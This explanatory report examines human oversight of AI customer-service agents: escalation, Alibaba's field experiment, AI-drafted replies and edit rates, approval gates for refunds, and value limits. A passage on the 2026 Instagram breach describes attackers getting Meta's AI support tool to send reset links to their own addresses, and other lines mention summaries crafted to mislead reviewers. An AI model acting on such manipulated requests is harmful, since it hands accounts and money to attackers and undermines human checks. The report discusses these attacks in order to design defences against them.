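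By default, the software transfers the customer to a live operator if nobody picks up the question within 60 seconds, or if no answer comes within 300 seconds. If those two periods run one after the other, a customer could wait six minutes for an answer and then join a second queue.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* instead uses a default answer when nobody responds in time. In its example, a customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one, so the AI agent sends a person a question with fixed options and a default. This is safe if the default is to ask the customer which order she means. If the default were to cancel the newer order, this would be level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless somebody objects in time.

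Customers benefit because they do not have to switch to another person or explain everything again. ASAPP also says that one operator can help with several conversations at once and that full escalations become less frequent, but it publishes no comparison with ordinary takeovers. The risk is that the operator answers only the question she is asked. If the AI agent asks whether the company can refund money to an account it has never used, she might correctly reply "yes, after an identity check", and the agent would then refund a charge that was only a hold. An operator who had taken over the case would have more reason to look at the payments first.

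Asking therefore suits cases in which the AI agent can identify exactly what it is missing. A takeover seems better when the AI agent may have misunderstood the problem, or when the customer no longer wants to deal with it. Some products offer both options on the same screen. Smart Customer Service, a trade publication relying on the vendor's description, reports that operators using GetVocal's Control Center can guide an AI agent, approve its requests or take over the conversation.

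### The experiment at Alibaba

In 2024 Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, had about 38,000 customer-service operators, gig workers who each handled about three chats at a time remotely. That May, Alibaba built an AI agent that could run a whole chat. It used a language model to identify the problem from the customer's orders and earlier chats, ask follow-up questions and apply the decision trees that operators also followed.

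Alibaba gave the AI agent only standard requests, more than half of them about payments. Wang and colleagues call these chats AI-eligible. An operator supervised each one while handling other chats herself, with help from two monitoring programs. The intention monitor checked for changes in what the customer wanted and for requests outside the AI agent's range. The sentiment monitor checked for frustration or doubts about the service. When either program detected a problem, it passed the chat to the operator, who could also take over earlier on her own judgement. Once she had taken over, she had to finish the case.

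The researchers randomly divided 647 operators into 302 who supervised the AI agent and 345 who handled every chat themselves. Nobody used the AI agent from 1 to 14 August 2024, and the first group used it from 15 to 31 August. The researchers compared how each group's results changed between the two periods. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of lasting differences between operators, such as one being faster than another.

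The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were AI-eligible. The AI agent handled only about 11,500 of these, because the rest came from the control group or from the first two weeks. The data include how long each chat lasted and whether the customer returned with the same problem within seven days, which happened in 43% of cases. Customers rated 17% of the chats, with an average rating of 3.57 on a scale from one to five.

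Among AI-eligible chats, deployment shortened the average chat by about 15% and lowered the average rating by 0.41 points. The repeat-contact rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent made little difference to whether problems got solved. However, the uncertainty around the 2.3-point estimate ranges from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a similar rise of 2.5 points, which was statistically significant. A modest increase in unsolved problems is therefore quite possible.

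Wang and colleagues' percentages for duration need correcting. They analysed the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is roughly right only for small coefficients. A coefficient *b* corresponds to a change of *e*^*b* − 1, so their largest increase, a coefficient of 0.408, is about 50% rather than 40.8%, and their largest decrease, −0.646, is about 48% rather than 64.6%.

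### Results by type of escalation

The researchers studied the takeovers by sorting the AI agent's chats into four groups, based on whether and how each was escalated. They paired each chat with a similar one that an operator in the control group had handled alone, which gave 11,069 pairs. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from the operators' chats, with the durations converted as above.

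| Type of escalation | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat-contact rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, triggered by software | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Emotional, triggered by software | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Started by the operator | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |
| None | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

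Operators had to take over 65% of the chats, even though Alibaba had given the AI agent only standard requests. Customers rated chats with technical takeovers as highly as chats handled by a person throughout, and came back about as often. The chats with technical takeovers took longer, but their duration includes the AI agent's turns, so it does not show how much of the operator's time a takeover used.

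After emotional escalations, customers were much less satisfied and more likely to contact the centre again. When operators took over on their own initiative, customers' ratings fell by less, and they may have become less likely to contact the centre again. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. Operators' own takeovers and technical escalations tended to come early, when the customer was only moderately annoyed, but emotional escalations came late.

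Customers whose chats never went to an operator (the last row of the table) came back no more often than usual, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way the AI agent communicated caused the lower ratings. These chats were so common that they account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, if each group is weighted by its share, while the emotional escalations account for less than a fifth. Most of the fall would therefore have remained even if Alibaba had made every late handover to an operator as good as a chat with a person.

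### Less effort after emotional escalations

Wang and colleagues also found that operators who took over after an emotional escalation sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. According to a language model's scores of the transcripts, operators asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions after emotional escalations, and were proactive in 44% of these chats, compared with 57% of the technical ones. Empathy scores were about the same for every type of escalation. Human raters checked 500 of the transcripts and mostly agreed with the model's scores.

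The researchers attribute this to learned helplessness, a psychology term for giving up because you believe nothing you do will matter. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu says operators put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

That may be right, but the researchers did not ask operators what they thought, and some of the evidence has simpler explanations. Operators contributed only 43% of the exchanges in emotional cases, compared with 65% in technical ones. But when operators take over late, the AI agent has already handled more of the chat, so their share would be lower even if they worked equally hard afterwards. They might also ask fewer questions because the AI agent has already asked them, or offer weaker solutions because the customer wants something that is against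 the rules. Their responses were only about a second slower than after technical escalations, and the confidence intervals overlap. The clearest sign of lower effort is the drop in proactive behaviour, although operators also have less opportunity to be proactive when a chat has no good solution.

Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba paid operators by volume for chats that the AI agent could handle, but adjusted their pay by a quality bonus for chats that it could not. An operator with three chats open therefore had a financial reason to focus on the chats that the agent could not handle. This might explain why operators took so long to step in when some chats went wrong. It cannot by itself explain why emotional cases received less effort than technical ones, because operators were paid the same for both.

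### Why the comparison between types is weaker than it looks

Alibaba randomised which operators had the AI agent, so the overall 0.41-point fall in ratings is good evidence about this system. The type of escalation was not randomised, so the researchers tried to compensate by matching chats on the kind of problem, the customer's history, the operator's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. These all describe the start of the chat, but the sentiment monitor selected chats by what happened later.

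In a hypothetical case, 100 customers ask about an expired coupon, and 20 of them get angry whoever tells them it has expired. The sentiment monitor puts the AI agent's 20 angry customers in the emotional group. They are matched with control customers who opened their chats in the same way, most of whom stayed calm. The emotional group would then give worse ratings even if the AI agent had written exactly what an operator would have written.

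The first message is also a poor predictor of who will become angry. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), customers in the emotional group began at 1.73 and those in the technical group began slightly more annoyed, at 1.84. Matching customers on opening mood can therefore do little to separate those whom the AI agent made angry from those who would have become angry anyway.

Selection may also make the operators' own takeovers look more effective than they were. Operators may have chosen chats they knew how to solve, which would lower the repeat-contact rate even if stepping in early had no benefit. For chats with no escalation, the bias probably runs the other way. These went smoothly enough that neither the software nor the operator intervened, so difficult customers are unlikely to explain their low ratings.

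The four groups together cover all the AI agent's matched chats, so much of this selection should cancel out. The differences in rating, weighted by each group's share of chats, average −0.45, close to the −0.41 from the randomised comparison. The overall average is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the breakdown by type is not. If selection exaggerates the damage in emotional cases, some other group must have done worse than the table shows.

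Another problem with the ratings is that most customers gave none. Overall response rates were similar for the two sets of operators, but customers rated about 23% of chats in the emotional comparison and 15–17% in the other three. Angry customers may be more willing to leave a score, which would make the average look worse than the typical experience.

A better test would randomise the timing of the intervention. A company could set its sentiment monitor to react at the first sign of annoyance in a random half of its chats and at the usual point in the rest, then compare the two groups, including chats that never escalated. Early intervention plausibly helps, which is consistent with the QUT research on late offers of help, but the size of the benefit is unknown until someone runs such a test.

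### Benefits for other customers and the case for specialists

The AI agent also affected AI-ineligible chats, which operators still handled entirely themselves. Operators who supervised the agent received ratings 0.09 points higher on these chats and finished them about 2% faster. They switched away from them slightly less often and were away from each one for about six seconds less. They still had the same number of chats open, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent's chats required less of their attention. The quality bonus, which applied to AI-ineligible chats, may have encouraged operators to give that attention to them.

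The gain on AI-ineligible chats was only 0.09 points, but these chats made up 94.2% of the total, so it offset the much larger loss on the AI agent's own chats. The average rating across all chats did not change significantly. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once AI-eligible chats made up about 18% of the total. This is only a rough estimate, because the effects would probably change as the share grew, but a company that automates half its chats should not count on the same result.

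The experiment raises the question of whether supervision should be a separate job. Specialists could watch the AI agent's chats more closely and step in before customers lost patience. But they would spend their days with customers the AI agent had already disappointed, and might gradually lose touch with the ordinary work. Of dealing with negative emotions all the time, Lu asks, "Who wants that?" She suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone who does the job.

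With mixed roles, operators keep their skills and the company keeps the gain on other chats, but an operator who is busy with another customer may notice trouble too late. Wang and colleagues favour neither arrangement in general and suggest that a faster sentiment monitor could make mixed roles work better. Every operator who supervised the AI agent in their experiment had a mixed role, so the disadvantages of specialists and their supposed speed are untested predictions.

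### What newer field tests add

The Alibaba system dates from 2024, and AI agents have improved greatly since then. The best models now solve nearly all the tasks in simulated telecom support. A current agent would probably need technical help in far fewer than 44% of standard chats. Whether customers would like it better is less certain, since they gave low ratings even when the older system seemed to have solved their problem.

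*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes a newer test that randomly assigned customers to an AI agent or to an older bot that followed fixed scripts. Each handled more than 17,000 conversations. The AI agent completed 80.8% of them without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the scripted bot, and operators spent about 30% less time per customer. The AI agent's average satisfaction score was slightly lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.45. This is in the same direction as Alibaba's result, although this test compared the AI agent with a bot rather than a person.

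Another online test, in March 2026, shows why a company should not measure takeovers by its AI agent's replies. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) compared two versions of a conversational assistant on about 2,700 users. With the new version, the share of replies that offered a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that transferred a customer on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, but the overall rate of transfers to a person fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. The paper treats this as evidence that the assistant was not keeping customers from the help they needed. It could also mean that customers found another way to reach an operator.

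Both newer tests measure how many customers reach an operator, but not how well the operator then handles the case. Their results suggest that better software reduces some causes of takeovers more than others. When the new AI agent was compared with the old scripted bot, transfers caused by technical failures fell from 1.7% to 0.6% of conversations, while the share in which customers asked for a person barely changed, from 11.8% to 11.7%.

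## Replies drafted by AI and sent by an operator

When AI drafts replies, it writes only to the operator, who decides what the customer sees. This keeps the AI from telling the customer something before an operator is involved, as happens with a takeover. However, it requires an operator in every conversation, including the easy ones.

Suppose Ms Varga's message, "You charged me twice", arrives on an operator's screen. The software reads the chat, looks up her bookings and searches the company's documents for the rule on duplicate charges. It then shows a draft reply beside the chat: "I'm sorry about the double charge. We will refund €240 to your new account within ten days." The operator can send the draft with one click, edit it, or discard it and write a new one.

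The operator has to check the draft's apology against the payment record, because the second €240 may be only a hold. She also has to check the promised refund against the refund policy and the rule about new accounts. When she sends the reply, she approves only the message, so if the same software can pay the refund, the company needs a separate control on the payment.

### Who works faster and who works better

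Three field studies have measured what happens when operators receive such drafts. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 operators at a large software company, some of whom received a tool that suggested replies. The tool also linked to the company's technical documents, so operators could compare the suggestions with the documents. Most of those operators got it between autumn 2020 and early 2021. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations older than the models a company would buy today. Managers chose who got access and when, so the study used difference-in-differences, with operators who did not have the tool yet as the comparison group. A small randomised pilot, in which 22 operators used the tool, gave similar results.

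*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger randomised test. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a drafting tool to 2,895 of 5,940 operators, all with less than a year in the job. The tool wrote two lines at the start of a chat, a diagnosis and a proposed solution, and the operator handled the rest without it.

In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (*Management Science*), Zhang and Narayandas studied 138 operators and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. The results below come from *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary by Harvard Business School AI Institute. According to the *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, operators received the tool on many different dates, and the researchers tested whether operators' characteristics predicted when they received it.

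| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues | Zhang and Narayandas, in the Harvard Business School AI Institute summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of suggestions | 38% of suggestions | In 21.5% of chats | No figure |
| Speed | 15% more problems solved per hour | Chats 1.1% shorter | Replies 22% faster |
| Quality | No clear change in the share of problems solved or in customer satisfaction | Ratings up 0.04 points out of 5; repeat contacts unchanged | Customer sentiment much better on cancellations, barely better on repeat complaints |
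| Who gained most | Newer and less skilled operators | Operators with low ratings | Newer operators |

At the software company, a 15% gain means the same work takes about 13% fewer operator hours. Alibaba saved only 5.7 seconds per chat. Its chats were already much shorter, at about eight minutes compared with 43 at the software company, and operators used the tool in only about a fifth of them.

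All three studies measured quality separately from speed. At Alibaba, customers liked the service slightly more but came back with the same problem within three days just as often. Ni and colleagues point out that the tool did not change what operators were allowed to offer. Zhang and Narayandas found something similar with repeat complaints, many of which came from recurring delivery problems that no message could fix. A company that judges drafts only by customer ratings may therefore learn how pleasant they are to read, but not whether they help solve the problem.

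A fast reply can also make customers mistake the operator for a chatbot. In Zhang and Narayandas's study, customers who had just dealt with a failed chatbot suspected they were still talking to one if the operator answered too quickly. Slower replies improved their mood.

The best operators gained least, and some did worse. At the software company, the least skilled fifth of operators solved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. At Alibaba, AI drafts raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the lowest-rated fifth of operators and lowered them by an estimated 0.28 points for the highest-rated fifth.

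The Alibaba figures for each skill level are probably exaggerated. Ni and colleagues ranked operators by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment, and some of those at the bottom had just had an unlucky month, so their ratings would have recovered without the tool. Comparing them with equally low-rated operators in the control group would remove this bias, but the published model appears to adjust only for each operator and each day, with no separate trend for each fifth of operators. Among operators with the tool, the lowest fifth's average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98. That rise of 0.80 is almost exactly the effect that Ni and colleagues attribute to the tool. The same bias could explain part of the fall among the top operators.

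The overall average does not have this weakness, because Alibaba assigned the tool at random. One sign of harm among the best operators is also harder to attribute to luck. Their customers' repeat-contact rate rose by 0.9 percentage points, while the other four groups showed no change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for a similar distortion in their own data and found no strong evidence of it.

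### What happens when the draft is wrong

Productivity gains do not show that operators catch wrong drafts. An operator who sent every draft unread would also work faster, and if most drafts were good, her average results might improve too. To measure oversight, researchers would need the miss rate, which here means the share of wrong drafts that operators sent. Neither Brynjolfsson and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues measured it, and the summary of Zhang and Narayandas's study gives no figure.

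Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that giving operators the final say makes incorrect suggestions less likely to reach customers. That is plausible, and operators did ignore most of the tool's suggestions. But a low acceptance rate is not evidence of careful checking, because an operator may ignore a good draft when she has already typed her own answer.

An appendix to the Alibaba paper comes closest to testing whether operators check the drafts. Ni and colleagues used keywords to infer each draft's topic, such as a refund or a repair, and compared it with the category the operator recorded at the end of the chat. Operators used 22.8% of the drafts that matched and 19.1% of those that did not. If all the mismatched drafts had been wrong and operators had been checking well, the second figure should have been close to zero.

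However, a mismatch is only a rough sign of error. The measure often counts a harmless line such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch, and "used" includes drafts that the operator corrected before sending. The operator also chose the final category after seeing the draft, which may have influenced the choice. A draft can also match the topic and still be wrong. For example, a draft that promised Ms Varga a refund for a temporary hold would count as a match because she had asked about a refund. The true miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than 19.1%.

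In the same data, better operators seem to have been choosier. The top fifth used mismatched drafts 21% less often than matched ones, and the bottom fifth only 8% less often. Ni and colleagues call the gaps similar because they are close in percentage points (4.2 and 3.4), but the top operators used far fewer drafts of either kind. In a survey five months after the experiment, about half of the 35 operators of the highest rank who left comments raised concerns about accuracy.

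Operators in the bottom fifth took an average of 7.7 seconds to accept or reject a draft, and those in the top fifth took 6.4 seconds. That is enough time to read two lines and compare them with the customer's message, but probably not enough to open a payment record and work out whether a charge is a hold.

The two papers differ on why the best operators' quality slipped. At the software company, these operators followed more suggestions over the months, even as their quality fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these operators may have accepted adequate drafts instead of taking the time to write better ones, which would resemble automation bias. Ni and colleagues reject over-reliance as the main cause at Alibaba, because the top operators used the tool less than most. They suggest that the tool disrupted how these operators handled several chats at once, since those who used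 it spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly later on. Neither explanation has been tested by giving operators drafts with known errors.

Another worry is that operators who rely on drafts will forget how to answer without them, and then be unable to judge them. The early evidence is reassuring. When the software company's tool broke down, operators who had used it for three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true only of those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. However, this estimate of speed comes from rare breakdowns, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on whether operators solved the customers' problems in those chats.

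### Using edit rates to decide what goes out unreviewed

A company can use records of which drafts operators send, edit or discard to decide which types of request still need an operator's review. For each type, it calculates the share of drafts that operators send unchanged, known as the acceptance rate, and the share they edit. If operators have sent 98% of several thousand drafts about opening hours unchanged, the company might let the software answer those questions without review. It would still have operators review drafts about refunds, because they edit those more often and mistakes are more expensive.

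At Alibaba, operators sent an unedited AI draft in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%. In the rest, nearly four chats out of five, they used nothing the tool had written. A company that leaves out discarded drafts will overestimate how good its software is and how strong the case for automation is, because about 80% of the drafts that operators did use needed no edit.

Even with the right count, few edits can mean either good drafts or careless reading. Let *w* be the share of drafts that are wrong and *m* the miss rate. If operators change a draft only when it is wrong, and always correct it, the share they change is

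*E* = *w*(1 − *m*)

The company sees *E* but neither *w* nor *m*. The table shows three contact centres in which operators change 2% of drafts.

| Miss rate | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Corrected by operators | Sent to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 180 |

All three centres have the same edit rate, but in the third, 18% of customers get a wrong answer. In each centre, removing the operators would add 20 wrong replies per 1,000. A low edit rate therefore shows that operators change very little, but not that the replies are right. The third centre could reasonably conclude that its reviews are almost useless, but it needs better drafts or better reviews, and automation would provide neither.

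A trend in the edit rate is just as ambiguous. During Alibaba's four weeks, operators sent more and more drafts unedited, while the share they edited stayed about the same. Ni and colleagues attribute the overall rise in use to growing familiarity with the tool, but the same pattern would have appeared if operators had stopped reading the drafts. Workload may also matter: 67% of the operators surveyed said they tended to follow the tool at busy times, when they have least time to check. But in the logs, use fell by 0.6 percentage points for each extra chat an operator had open.

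A company can learn more about how well operators check drafts by looking at what they change. Correcting "€240" to "€204" alters only two characters but may prevent a wrong payment, which rewriting a whole greeting would not. It therefore helps to count changes to amounts, dates, promises and statements of policy separately from changes of tone. The company can also record whether the operator opened the payment record before approving the reply. If she approved a refund message in two seconds without looking at the payments, her approval is almost no evidence that the draft was right.

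The most informative check is to have a second operator answer a random sample of the same questions without seeing the drafts. Where her answer differs from the one the customer received, someone can find out which was correct. This gives an estimate of *w* that does not depend on how carefully the first operator read. It requires an extra answer for every sampled case, so a company might reserve it for types of request it is thinking of automating.

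Good drafts also don't guarantee that customers will like the software on its own. Ratings at Alibaba rose slightly when operators used drafts, but they fell in the later experiment described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, where an AI agent ran the chats. The two systems did different jobs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests testing unreviewed replies on a random share of customers before extending them to everyone.

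Once a type of reply goes out unreviewed, the company can no longer measure how often operators edit the drafts. If the refund policy changes the following month and the software keeps quoting the old one, the error will not show up in the edit rate that justified automation. The company can keep measuring that rate by continuing to send a small random share of the drafts to operators.

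## How approval before a critical action works

An approval gate can hold Ms Varga's refund for a separate decision, even after an operator has sent her the drafted reply. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, offers such a pause in its AI agent, Fin. Intercom's *Human-in-the-loop approvals for Fin Procedures* suggests using it for refunds, exceptions to policy, account closures and data deletion. Fin stays in the conversation while a staff member decides, then resumes where it stopped.

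### The gate step by step

The AI agent has to propose Ms Varga's new payout account and her €240 refund separately. A proposal has to contain the exact values that the payment system will use, such as the booking number, the amount and the account. If a proposal contained only "refund the customer", the AI agent could fill in the details after the reviewer had approved it.

Next, a rule in ordinary program code decides whether the proposal needs a reviewer. As with escalation, a customer's messages might sway a language model, so AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against leaving this decision to a model that has read the same messages as the AI agent. AWS's fixed rules are based on the type of action and the circumstances, such as the time of day, the location of the request and recent anomalies. A language model may also assess the risk, as long as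 the fixed rules check its assessment. A cautious company could let the model raise the risk level but never lower it.

If the proposal needs approval, the software saves it and stops. It should save the proposal outside the chat, so that Ms Varga can close her browser without losing her place. It then shows the reviewer what she needs in order to decide.

| What the reviewer sees | In Ms Varga's case |
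|---|---|
| The request | "You charged me twice", and her wish to use a new account |
| The proposed action | Pay €240, once, to the account ending in 7731 |
| The evidence | Both payment records with their current status, and the result of the identity check |
| The policy | The rules on duplicate charges and on new payout accounts |
| The effect | €240 leaves the company, which may not get it back if the account belongs to someone else |

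AWS also recommends including the AI agent's reasoning, with the key factors highlighted because the full record is too long to read. The evidence should come directly from the payment system, because the AI agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistakes, as it can in a takeover. An attacker may also try to shape the summary. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Hall says that complete evidence shortens a decision from minutes to 10–30 seconds, but he gives no data, and a fast approval may be careless.

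The reviewer can now approve, edit or reject the proposal. Suppose she finds that €36 of the second charge was a legitimate fee and reduces the refund to €204. The software should check the edited proposal against the same rules again, because otherwise a slip that turned €240 into €2,400 would avoid the stricter checks on large refunds. Ms Varga had agreed to €240, so the AI agent also has to tell her that the refund is now €204.

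A rejection should go back to the AI agent with a reason. Developers can easily get this wrong in LangChain, a widely used set of tools for building AI agents. LangChain gives the reviewer a fourth choice, "respond", which replaces the tool's result with her message. It is meant for answering the AI agent's questions. LangChain's documentation warns developers not to use it for refusals, because the software treats the message as a successful result. If a reviewer responded "only after another identity check", the AI agent might tell Ms Varga that her refund was on its way.

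After an approval, the system should execute the saved proposal exactly as the reviewer saw it, rather than ask the AI agent to write the instruction again, since the model might write it differently. The system also has to match each approval to the right proposal. Intercom's *Submit human input to a Fin Procedure HITL step* requires each answer to include the identifier of the paused step. LangChain's default mode groups several actions into one request and matches the decisions to them by order. If the approval screen listed Ms Varga's two actions in a different order, the system could apply a rejection of the new account to the refund. Another mode avoids this by asking for a separate decision on each action.

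The system should also execute the action only once. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a design in which the AI agent's program restarts from the beginning after an approval. The program reads the results of completed steps from a log, executes the approved step and continues. Without the log, the restart could repeat an earlier payment. Just before paying, the software should recheck the payment record, because the bank may have released the hold while the request was waiting.

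Finally, the system records what happened. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide to automating the response to computer incidents, says that one record should combine the evidence, the proposed action, the person who decided, the deadline and what the system actually executed. AWS adds the times at which the reviewer received the request and answered it. Cloudflare's sample code stores the decision, the person, the time and a reason, but its audit table has no column for the amount or the evidence. Its approval button also enters every reviewer as "admin", so unless developers replace that placeholder, nobody can later tell who approved a refund. Ready-made reports may also have gaps. For example, Fin's reporting on approval steps covers email but not chat.

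### Why the gate belongs in the software that acts

A payment needs software that blocks it without a valid approval, whatever the model writes. If a rule such as "never refund more than €200 without approval" appears only in the AI agent's instructions, the model will probably follow it most of the time. But the model processes the rule as text, alongside everything the customer writes, and nothing else stops the payment if it misjudges a case. Hall's sample code puts a $500 limit on billing disputes in the instructions and leaves the model to decide when to call a supervisor. That may be acceptable for transferring a chat, where the worst result is an unhelpful conversation.

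This software can sit in two places. LangChain's check sits in the program around the model, where it compares every tool call with a policy the developer has set. Stripe, a payment company, puts its check in the payment system. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a company can tag the digital key its AI agent logs in with. Stripe then applies default approval rules when the agent tries to create a refund, cancel a subscription or send a payment. Nobody can approve their own request. Stripe carries out the action itself after an approval and changes nothing after a denial, so the payment waits even if a bug in the company's program skips the check. The default rules apply only to tagged keys, so an AI agent with an ordinary key would presumably lack this protection.

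In spring 2026, attackers got into thousands of Instagram accounts through High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that Instagram's owner, Meta, provided for people who were locked out. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug, the system did not properly check that the email address belonged to the account. Attackers entered their own addresses and used the links to set new passwords. They could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

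The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta describes its count as an upper bound because some of these people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) cites a higher figure from the *New York Times* of about 34,000 affected users, roughly 20,000 of whom had their accounts compromised. Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the breach.

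Meta writes that the tool "worked properly" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Press reports give the AI a larger role. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) describes videos in which attackers ask the chatbot to link an account to an address they control. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a security site that calls this a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker tricks a helper into using powers the attacker lacks.

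Both accounts imply that the software that sends the link must compare the address with the one on file and refuse if they differ. Meta says it will fix this check before relaunching the tool. Human reviewers would be a poor substitute, because a program can compare two addresses faster and more reliably than a person. They would be more useful for handling the cases the check blocks, including those where the owner really has lost access to the old address.

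### What makes an action critical

Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, calls for human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. A contact centre needs more concrete criteria, starting with the amount of money involved and then whether the company can undo the action. The company can cancel a voucher it issued by mistake, but it may never recover a bank transfer to a stranger or restore deleted data.

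Some actions are critical even though they cost the company nothing, because they change a customer's access or legal position. Changing the email address on an account can give someone else control of it, and cancelling travel insurance by mistake can leave a customer without cover if she falls ill abroad.

The same action can also be routine for one customer and dangerous for another. If the company cuts off a telephone line by mistake, most customers can manage for a day without it, but a customer whose medical alarm depends on the line may not be safe. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, an article for the trade publication *CX Today*, Carter (2026) therefore includes vulnerable customers among the cases where a person should step in.

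Doubt about identity can make even a small request critical. Carter suggests stopping when the customer's name, voice or device does not match the record, when the customer retries repeatedly in one session, or when the amount requested suddenly rises. Phrases such as "lost phone" or "change payout" should also prompt a check, but honest customers use them too, so they are not grounds for refusal.

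The table shows how these criteria apply to ten common actions when the customer has passed the usual identity check and the case is otherwise routine.

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the status of a booking | Automatic | Changes nothing |
| Resend a receipt to the registered address | Automatic | The information goes only where it went before |
| Move a delivery to another day, free of charge | Customer confirmation | The customer knows which day suits her and can change it again |
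| Stop a subscription from renewing | Customer confirmation | She is entitled to decide, and the main risk is a misunderstanding |
| Make a small refund to the original card | Customer confirmation | Fixed rules can check that she is eligible, and the possible loss is small |
| Make a refund above the value limit | Reviewer approval | An error costs more than the review |
| Change the payout account | Reviewer approval | An error can misdirect all later payments |
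| Close an account and delete its data | Reviewer approval | The company may be unable to restore it |
| Restore access for someone who can use none of the registered contact details | Never automated | The software has nothing reliable to compare her with |
| Refuse help to a customer in financial hardship | Never automated | The decision depends on her circumstances and may do serious harm |

"Never automated" means an operator handles the case and makes the decision. In the other rows, the AI agent can do the preparation. Any sign of fraud or vulnerability should move an action to a stricter control. Even reading data is safe only after the identity check, because an impostor could use a booking to find out when somebody will be away from home.

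Some vendors recommend stricter controls. AWS recommends a reviewer even for low-risk changes, and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external communications. Every message to a customer is an external communication, so a contact centre that followed this literally would need approval for every reply. AWS warns in the same guide that sending everything to reviewers produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Stripe's default rules require approval for subscription cancellations, which the table leaves to the customer. This requirement may suit a company whose AI agent is new, but it protects the company from its own software more than it protects the customer, who might reasonably resent needing permission to cancel.

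### Setting a value limit

For refunds and credits, the company still has to choose a value limit, the amount above which a reviewer decides. Unlike the confidence threshold discussed earlier, which used a score for each case, a value limit uses averages for a whole type of action, so it works even when the scores are unreliable. Let *h* be the cost of a review, *q* the share of proposals that are wrong, *m* the miss rate, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.

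A review prevents a loss only if the proposal is wrong and the reviewer notices. This happens in a share *q*(1 − *m*) of cases, so the average saving per review is *q*(1 − *m*)*L*. The review pays for itself when

*q*(1 − *m*)*L* > *h*

which gives the value limit

*L* > *h* / (*q*(1 − *m*))

The table shows the limit for a review that costs $3.

| Wrong proposals | Miss rate | Value limit |
|---|---|---|
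| 2% | 30% | $214 |
| 2% | 80% | $750 |
| 0.5% | 30% | $857 |
| 10% | 30% | $43 |

Suppose a wrong refund would cost $240 and 2% of proposed refunds are wrong. Without review, errors cost an average of $4.80 per proposal. If review costs $3 per proposal and reviewers miss 30% of the errors, the remaining errors cost $1.44 per proposal. The total is then $4.44, slightly less than the cost without review. If reviewers miss 80% of the errors, the total rises to $6.84, and the company would do better without review.

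The limit rises when reviewers miss more errors because each review then prevents less loss, but larger refunds are no safer to automate. A company that measures a miss rate of 80% should try to improve its reviews before it raises the limit to $750. The next section explains why reviewers miss errors and what helps them.

The loss can also differ from the amount of the refund. If the company usually recovers half of what it pays out wrongly, a loss of $214 corresponds to a refund of about $429. A company that calculates the error rate *q* from all its refunds may underestimate it for large ones, which are more attractive to thieves. Refunds to new accounts probably need a separate estimate, and at an error rate of 10% the limit for them would be $43.

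The same calculation shows when a second reviewer is worth paying for. If the first reviewer misses 30% of errors and the second catches 70% of those, the second review is worth its cost above about $700. This assumes the second reviewer is just as good at catching the errors that got past the first. If both see the same misleading summary, the second reviewer will probably catch fewer, and the limit should be higher.

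### What the formula leaves out

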